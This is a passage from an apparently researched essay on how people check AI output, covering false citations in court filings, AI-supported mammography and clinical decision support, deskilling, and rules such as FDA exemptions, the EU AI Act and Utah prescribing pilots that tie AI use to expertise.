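The first check requires little skill, but not everyone has access to a complete database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, contrast Canada, where a free public database covers courts throughout the country, with the United States, where commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. The largest free American databases have gaps. In their test, the free database CourtListener returned no result for 132 genuine citations. A person without a subscription who cannot find a case may not know whether it is fake or missing from the database.

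A layperson can spot some errors of the third kind. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI, gives the example of an AI citing an article in China's Civil Code about a married couple's joint property as a rule about their joint debts. A layperson could see the problem by reading the article. But a layperson may not know that a later court has overturned a ruling, and CourtListener does not show this.

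*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how an easily detected error can become harder to detect. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. That version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the first version, but someone had to compare each claim with the ruling to expose the second. The defendants' lawyers did so and complained again.

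Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs written before ChatGPT, then asked AI systems with access to the web and legal databases to find them. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. It also found more than ten citation mistakes that the human authors had made.

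However, only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, even though about a quarter of the citations in the full collection were false. False citations should be much rarer in ordinary briefs, so an even larger share of the flags there would be false alarms. A newer system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, was correct on 76% of the passages it flagged but found only 63% of the errors. Somebody still has to sort real errors from false alarms, and for misdescribed rulings this can take a lawyer.

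### Whether better tools have made the errors subtler

Specialised legal research tools base their answers on real documents they retrieve from a database. This should prevent most invented cases, but the AI can still misread the real ones. If it does, better tools would replace invented cases, which anyone can catch, with misreadings that take a lawyer to catch.

The best-known test, Stanford's *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), covered tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had claimed to reduce or avoid hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. These figures include false statements of law and real sources that did not support the answer, as well as invented cases, so a lawyer using the tools would have found invented cases far less often. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the companies appear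 to have updated the products since, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out.

Court records show that AI tools sold to lawyers still produce false citations, but not how often. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, from May 2025, lawyers relied on Lexis+ AI, and Charlotin lists one fabricated and two misrepresented cases. In *United States v. Farris*, from April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant. Vaquill estimates that between a quarter and a third of the American lawyers' cases that name a tool involve one sold to lawyers, but most entries don't name any tool.

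Ordinary chatbots have improved unevenly. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in a brief with ten citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 models | about 25% | about 94% |
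| Best GPT-4o model (2024) | 1.23% | about 12% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 6.57% | about 49% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that errors occur independently. The newer models also cited more cases per document than the older ones, and GPT-4o cited lesser-known cases than GPT-3.5. A person therefore has more citations to check and is less likely to recognise them. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. The recent fall in court cases involving false citations counts against that conclusion, and the test included no model from 2026. The test also left out errors of the third kind, so it cannot show whether they had become more common.

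*A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. But such errors had already appeared in *Mata* in 2023, for which Charlotin lists seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation alongside ten fabricated cases.

A shift towards subtler errors is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. Better AI is only one possible cause. Lawyers who have read about *Mata* may now check that each case exists but not what it says, which would leave misdescribed cases in their filings even if the AI had not changed. Researchers could measure any such shift by having lawyers check every citation in random samples of filings from each year since 2022.

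### Filings and errors missing from the records

Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so the database cannot give an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, calculates one documented case for every 41,000 American lawsuits since the start of 2023. Most of those lawsuits probably involved no AI. If one in twenty did, the rate would be about one documented case for every 2,000 lawsuits involving AI.

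One study used AI-detection software to estimate that AI-generated text in federal filings by self-represented people rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such software is unreliable. If use did grow this fast, the number of court cases with false citations could rise even while the error rate fell.

The other gap is errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin told NPR that there were probably many more cases than the database contained (MPR News, 2025). An invented case is much easier to prove than a misleading description of a real one, so the database probably understates errors of the third kind the most. It will also miss AI advice that is legally accurate but unwise. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) includes arguments that quietly harm the client among AI's legal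 mistakes, and no court would list those as false citations.

One in 2,000 is also far below the 12% or 49% of unchecked ten-citation briefs that would contain a false citation at the error rates in Liu's test. Perhaps most people check their drafts, or use tools that make fewer errors than the free chatbots in the test. Or perhaps most false citations go unnoticed in court. The records don't show which explanation is right, so they can't be used to judge how well the present checks work.

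### Lawyers who did not look

Most of the lawyers in these cases seem to have had the expertise to check their citations but failed to do so. Any lawyer can look up a case, and many, including the lawyer in *Leiske*, admitted that they had not. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that another lawyer, whose filings a federal court reviewed in October 2026, admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Liu and colleagues report that others told courts they had run out of time.

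Some lawyers did not check their citations even after an opponent or a judge had caught false ones. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer kept using the same flawed methods. Masnick describes lawyers for an American campaign group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. By then they knew that AI could invent cases. Automation bias and haste may each explain part of this.

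Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the 129 law offices had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. We can't tell whether small firms did worse than large ones without knowing how many filings small firms make. But the pattern fits a lack of time and support, since a lawyer working alone has no junior colleague to look up the citations and no supervisor to make sure they were checked.

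Penalties may also be too small to change habits. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among American lawyers' cases with a recorded payment. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs two hours to check a brief that contains a fake citation. Skipping the check saves $600, so a $3,000 penalty outweighs the saving only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If just one brief in ten contains a fake, the penalty would be too small even if every fake were caught. Damage to a lawyer's reputation or client can cost far more than the fine, but a lawyer who has never been caught may not think about either.

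Lack of knowledge did matter in some cases. Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. This was a gap in their knowledge of AI, not of law, and another ten years of legal practice might not have filled it.

Errors of the third kind may be different, because a lawyer who opens the ruling can still misunderstand an unfamiliar area of law where a specialist might not. The records contain few clear examples, perhaps because such errors are less common or because the opponent and the judge misunderstood the ruling too.

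People without lawyers may not know that AI invents cases, may not be able to afford a database, and may not understand a ruling when they find it. A free database and a warning from the court would help them catch invented cases and false quotations. To recognize when a real case does not support their argument, they would still need someone to explain what the court decided, and they often turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer.

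## AI in routine medical care

A hospital can decide in advance which AI results an expert will review, whereas a court lets each lawyer decide whether to check a citation. The hospital can then follow its patients to see whether the arrangement works.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms.

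The table gives the main results. The detection rates in its first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| Result | Two radiologists, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
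| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The interim results also showed a 44% cut in reading work, according to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Reading each of 100 scans twice takes 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, enough to read every scan once and about 12 of them twice. If a radiologist must read every scan, the cut cannot exceed 50%, so this programme had already achieved most of the possible reduction.

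ecancer also credits AI with reducing cancers diagnosed in the years after screening by 12%. That difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the number of these cancers by 20% or more, and they succeeded.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed between that screening and the next. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

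The trial is strong evidence that good AI can replace many expert readings without many more missed cancers. It does not show that non-radiologists could do the remaining readings, because a radiologist still read every scan.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, helps explain why the sorting works. An older version of the AI, apparently the one used in the Swedish trial, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same was true in Sweden, about one in 20 of the scans that went to two radiologists contained a cancer that they found, compared with about one in 1,000 of the rest. The second radiologist therefore read the scans most likely to contain cancer. People reading the other scans alone might be expected to stop paying attention when cancers are so rare, but the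 number of cancers found between screenings gives no sign that this happened.

A newer version of the AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, which would halve the number that depend on a single reader. But it gave its top score to only about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, which radiologists had missed or which had grown since the scan. The older version did the same, so the improvement was limited to cancers that radiologists already find.

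### An AI that checks clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, patients mostly see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians (three years of academic training and a one-year internship). When they use Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician makes a decision and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual arrangement. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child with a heart defect.

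Each time a clinician completes part of the patient's record, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green mark means the AI found no problem. A yellow one offers advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes the final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the AI rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the AI, compared with about 57% without it, though two physicians who rated the same visit often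 disagreed about whether it contained an error.

Installing the tool was not enough to clearly reduce treatment errors. In the first month, they were only 4% lower with AI, which could be chance. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who were never shown the alerts the software recorded. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached people who ignored it, and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so these efforts may not explain the whole drop.

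OpenAI had a stake in the result. It funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and reporting.

OpenAI had no role in designing or analysing a later randomised trial at Penda, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with AI and 2.0% without it. Failures included patients returning with the same symptoms and clinicians missing a diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI, but its uncertainty range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

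Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. Better decisions may not have changed patients' health much within two weeks, or the trial may have been too small to detect the change. Its sample size was based on AI halving the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%.

An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged only 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified. At least 634 of those were responses to advice it had rated mostly or definitely safe, so the main problem was that clinicians did not act fully on good advice. More medical knowledge might also help people recognise when the AI is right.

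Clinicians also accepted some bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. The AI had made a harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians kept out the other 42%, a rate similar to that of the experts who looked for planted errors in teaching videos. Some may have done so by ignoring the AI, since clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases. However, clinicians fully removed a risk from their original notes in 118 cases.

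These results support giving AI to people with less training, because it improved their decisions. But none of the Penda studies compared physicians with clinical officers who used AI, so they do not show how far AI can make up for less training.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Fewer expert readings are safe only if the remaining experts keep their skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' work without AI before and after they got used to having it.

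Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months or so afterwards, that rate fell to 22.4% among the patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The fall in detection rates is worrying, but it's weak evidence that AI caused a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know how long doctors spent on each examination. The centres with the highest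 rates at the start also had the largest falls, which would happen if their early rates had been unusually high by chance.

The results with the AI switched on also suggest that something besides the doctors' skill had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite earlier trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. But with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or their patients or working conditions were different.

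The timing is also hard to reconcile with lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss other explanations for the fall by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months, but this argument counts equally against lost skill. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. If AI did cause the fall, they may have looked less carefully on days without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

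The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. This is reassuring, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study of AI in colonoscopy, reaches the opposite conclusion from the Polish study.

The Kenyan clinicians may also have learned from their AI. Among those who used it, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among colleagues who did not. The clinicians using the AI seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before it pointed them out. But they may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts, and nobody tested them without the AI.

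### Learning to program with AI

The evidence is firmer for people who are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that none had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

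The programmers who had used AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap reported as 17%, and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and AI users did worse on average at every level of experience. So programming expertise did not guarantee that people learned what they needed to check unfamiliar code.

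Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four programmers who only pasted in the code it wrote averaged 39%. Two others also let the AI write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86% and took less than five minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask questions.

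The programmers failed to gain a new skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost or stopped using one they already had. The programming result is more convincing because participants were randomly assigned, but it comes from a quiz taken right after a task of at most 35 minutes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that people do better work with AI, but that their ability to work without it does not improve or even declines. It adds that this does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

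Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Signs that people used AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two major contests. This may be because people who have to perform without AI are more careful to keep practising, or because the contests exclude those who don't.

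The danger seems smaller for experts already in work. A screening programme that needs 44% fewer readings could employ fewer radiologists and give each as many scans as before. Trainees are a greater concern, because they may never learn to read a scan without AI. The Swedish trial compared two ways of using radiologists and does not show how well people who trained with AI would do the same job.

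### Why these results look better than the planted-error experiments

The planted-error experiment with mammograms showed how badly radiologists can do when the AI is wrong, while the Swedish trial measured results across all scans. The Swedish radiologists may be just as bad at resisting wrong advice, but this does limited harm if the advice is usually right.

The Swedish AI also had the narrow task of looking for one disease in one type of image, and cancers that appeared later showed what screening had missed. The researchers checked that the tool was safe before the final results were available. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an analysis of the first 80,033 women, which gave no sign that detection had declined.

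Penda's AI had a much broader task, so Penda's staff had to work out when it should interrupt. In early tests, it gave more red alerts for missing details of patients' histories than clinicians could realistically have handled. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature. Physicians who rated the visits found diagnostic errors in 46% of those that ended with a red alert for the diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. The colour therefore helped show where a clinician should look again, but a diagnosis marked green could still be wrong. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of medical tests.

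Both workflows also relied less on people deciding for themselves when to check. In Sweden, a radiologist read every scan, and the score determined whether a second radiologist read it too. Kenyan clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Experts still had to test the tools, choose the thresholds and monitor the results, but they could do much of this once for thousands of patients. A patient who asks a general chatbot about methotrexate has none of these safeguards.

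## Rules that tie the use of AI to expertise

One way to protect that patient would be to let only clinicians use medical chatbots. Another would be to let her ask anything but require a clinician's approval before she gets the drug. Both are expertise gates, and governments, courts and companies already use several kinds. Most rely on a licence, a job title or an employer's word rather than evidence that a person can catch AI mistakes.

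### Medical software for professionals and for patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, lab results and treatment guidelines, and support a professional's judgement rather than replace it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

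Software that gives the same advice to patients or their carers counts as a device. A program that read the arthritis patient's record and suggested a methotrexate schedule to her doctor might be exempt, but it would be a device if it made the suggestion to the patient. FDA requirements can then apply, sometimes including review before sale, although the agency chooses not to enforce them for some low-risk products. Being classed as a device does not in itself ban patients from using the program.

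The reasoning is that professionals, unlike most patients, can judge the advice independently. The FDA also refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because nobody would have time to review the basis for the advice. For example, it does not intend to regulate certain programs that predict a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but it does regulate those that predict the risk over the next 24 hours.

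The exemption depends on what the software allows a professional to do, and nobody has to show that professionals catch its errors. Showing the basis for a recommendation does not guarantee a useful check either. In the skin disease study, explanations made lay people no better at telling when to follow the AI. The FDA also defines a professional broadly, as anyone with a state licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. This includes speech therapists and social workers, some of whom may know less about methotrexate than a patient who has taken it for ten years.

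The exemption gives companies a reason to exclude patients. OpenEvidence, an American chatbot that answers medical questions from published research, gives full access only to verified health professionals. Because this restriction depends on who the user is, it treats a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis the same as one who wants to change a dose.

### Competent oversight in the European Union

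The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the people who oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It does not mention a degree, a licence or a minimum rate of catching errors.

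The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan followed some bad advice. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this rule for police and border control.

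None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

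The amendment also weakened a broader duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee a particular level for any individual. Lawmakers wanted to spare companies, especially small ones, the cost of compliance. The change moved European law further away from testing what individual users can do.

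### Company policies, court rules and cybersecurity access

AI developers' terms of use require experts to be involved for some uses. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, businesses that use its models to give consumers advice in fields such as law, health care and finance must have a qualified professional review the advice before consumers receive it. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its products for tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

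These policies make the business responsible, but the developer usually cannot see whether a professional has read the advice, let alone how carefully. They also do little for someone who asks for herself. The arthritis patient can ask a general chatbot about methotrexate without anyone else seeing the answer.

Some courts require a certificate instead. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule, which would also have covered people without lawyers, but dropped it in 2024. Starr's rule requires a check but doesn't say who must do it, so a paralegal could. Such a check is better at catching invented cases than misdescribed rulings.

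Access schemes for cybersecurity models are meant to keep out attackers, though they may look like rules that require expertise. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, asks people to verify their identity before it relaxes some restrictions on security work. Testing whether people could spot errors in the model's code would not keep out skilled attackers, who would easily pass, and it might exclude honest beginners. There is a good case for tightening these schemes as models get stronger, because a malicious user can then do more damage. The same argument does not apply to honest users, since a stronger model gives them fewer wrong answers.

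### Utah's prescribing pilots

Prescription law has long limited prescribing to qualified professionals, and Utah is testing what happens when software can prescribe too. The state grants selected companies a temporary exemption from some licensing rules. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments.

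Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the exemption lasts for 12 months and does not stop patients from seeking compensation if the system physically harms them.

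Loosening review as evidence builds up is sensible, but these numbers of patients provide only limited evidence. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients, even if physicians recognised every serious error. Evidence from 100 or 500 patients may be good enough for acne creams, but it would be far too little for methotrexate.

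The final stage would also be slow to reveal a rare problem. If a physician samples 20 prescriptions a week and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, the physician would see such an error about once every 50 weeks, almost the full length of the agreement.

An earlier pilot with a company called Legion, which covers renewals of psychiatric drugs, also sets a minimum rate of agreement between the AI and physicians. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI's decisions must match theirs on more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the minimum rises to 99%. The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and it must refer a patient to a human clinician if it detects warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

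An agreement rate is a poor substitute for an error rate because it rises when physicians check less carefully. Suppose the AI is wrong on 4% of requests, and physicians never object to a correct decision. If they catch 40% of the errors, they disagree with 1.6% of the AI's decisions, and it passes with 98.4% agreement. If they catch 60%, agreement drops to 97.6% and the same AI fails. To keep less careful review from helping the AI pass, physicians could decide each case before seeing the AI's decision, or the state could plant some wrong renewals among the requests.

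The first of these pilots, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests, which should rule out methotrexate. This limit on what the AI may do protects patients from one of the most dangerous renewals without anyone having to judge the AI's answer.

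In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state about the Doctronic agreement, which it had learned of only after it was made. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), published the same month, a health policy researcher called the state's approach a flawed model for regulation. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that each agreement is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely. How much the state learns from these tests will depend on whether the reviewers would notice a mistake, which cannot be determined from how often they agree with the AI.

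### The report about Amazon

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon planned to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the story drew on internal emails and briefings about a series of outages in the company's online shop. The rule would have been a clear example of an approval requirement based on seniority.

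In a public statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. According to Amazon, an engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and only the first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor.

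It is unclear from the public record whether managers considered such a rule and then dropped it. If Amazon's account of the incident is right, a senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date. But correcting the wiki would protect everyone who relied on it, without hindering later changes. After a separate incident in its cloud business, Amazon did introduce mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a rule that applies to a risky action regardless of who performs it.

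### The user, the action or the reviewer

Restricting who can use the AI is the simplest rule to enforce, but it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Restricting only the actions that can cause harm still lets anyone ask questions. The accountant in the earlier example could then build a bookkeeping program for their own computer without permission, but would need a security review before putting clients' records online.

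An action gate fails when people can do harm without passing through it. The arthritis patient needs a prescription to get more methotrexate, but she may already have tablets at home in a bottle labeled for daily use. If she asks a chatbot whether the label is right, no prescription rule stops her from acting on its answer. A pharmacy check when she first received the bottle would have protected her, and so would a chatbot that reliably warned her.

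A rule can require a qualified second person to review AI-assisted work. The reviewer can catch errors that the user could not recognise, but reviewing adds to experts' workload, as curl's maintainers found. Suppose 100 junior engineers each make five AI-assisted changes a week, and a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to review one. Ten seniors would each spend almost 17 hours a week on reviews. If the rule covered only the tenth of changes that affect payments, logins or customer data, each senior would spend less than two hours. The seniors would then have time to review those changes carefully, and could review each other's changes in the same way.

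It can therefore make sense to combine these rules. For example, a company could let everyone use the AI, restrict a few dangerous actions, and choose reviewers for those actions by how well they catch the relevant errors.

### What a job title tells a reviewer

Seniority is an attractive requirement for using AI because it is easy to look up. But Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, show that an author's seniority can also distort code review. They asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. For each reviewer, they randomly varied whether a label described the author as a beginner or as one of the company's top engineers, and whether it disclosed the use of AI.

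Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as the work of a junior author. The differences were small, apparently less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Senior reviewers showed about the same bias as junior ones. The AI label made no detectable difference, perhaps because almost all the reviewers used AI to write code, or because some did not notice the label.

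Three of the four pieces of code contained deliberate bugs, but the study measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs reviewers found. It therefore does not show that reviewers miss more bugs in senior colleagues' code, and they left about as many comments under either label. In real reviews, though, a better impression of the code could lead to quicker approval. A rule that required extra review only for juniors would increase this risk, because a senior engineer's unnoticed AI mistake might get no review.

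Seniority may still carry some information. In an earlier study of more than two million code reviews at Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance than junior engineers. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias could account for roughly a third of this difference, though they compared two very different kinds of data. Better code may explain some of the rest. A company could still use seniority to help decide who reviews code, while hiding the author's job title from the reviewer.

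The AI label result matters for rules that only require disclosure. If reviewers treat AI-assisted code like any other code, a label will not by itself make them review it more carefully. The label could still help if it triggered a specific check, such as the test in which Bob tries to delete Alice's note.

### A licence compared with a short test

An invented example shows how a licence compares with a direct test of whether people catch errors. Suppose 1,000 people want authority to approve an AI system's answers about drug doses. Of these, 200 are good checkers who catch 70% of its errors, and the other 800 catch 30%. The 1,000 also include 200 people with a health care licence, of whom 120 are good checkers and 80 are weaker ones. The other 80 good checkers have no licence, but might be experienced pharmacy assistants or people who have cared for a sick relative for years.

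The test has 30 answers, 10 of which contain a planted error. To pass, a person must catch at least 6 of the errors and leave nearly all the correct answers alone. The table shows the expected results, assuming for simplicity that everyone meets the second requirement.

| Gate | Good checkers admitted | Good checkers excluded | Weaker checkers admitted | Average catch rate of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
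| Licence | 120 | 80 | 80 | 54% |
| Test | 170 | 30 | 38 | 63% |
| Licence and test | 102 | 98 | 4 | 69% |

The test wrongly admits 38 people and wrongly excludes 30, compared with 80 of each for the licence. Requiring both the test and the licence produces the best group of checkers but excludes almost half of the good ones.

The test's advantage depends on the pass mark. If people needed to catch only 5 of the 10 errors, the test would exclude just 9 good checkers but admit about 120 weaker ones, more than the licence does. There are four times as many weaker checkers as good ones, so even a small chance of passing by luck lets many of them in. A longer test would separate the groups better.

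The licence would also make fewer errors if it were more closely tied to the task. If 180 of the 200 licence holders were good checkers, it would wrongly admit only 20 people and wrongly exclude only 20. A pharmacist's licence may be nearly this accurate for methotrexate, but a general health care licence of the kind the FDA recognises probably isn't.

Like the planted-error experiments, a test measures whether people can recognise an error when they look for one, but not whether they will still be looking after a month at work. Employers could deal with this by occasionally planting errors in ordinary work, as Yin and colleagues proposed for a different reason.

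A licence also makes its holder accountable, which a test cannot do. A pharmacist who approves a fatal dose can lose their career, while someone who has passed a half-hour quiz may have little at stake. Licensed professionals are also trained for situations that no test of AI errors covers, such as a patient who turns out to be taking another drug. A hospital might therefore require a licence for the person responsible for the decision and a measured rate of catching errors for the person, possibly a different one, who checks the AI.

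### Whether to tighten the gate as models improve

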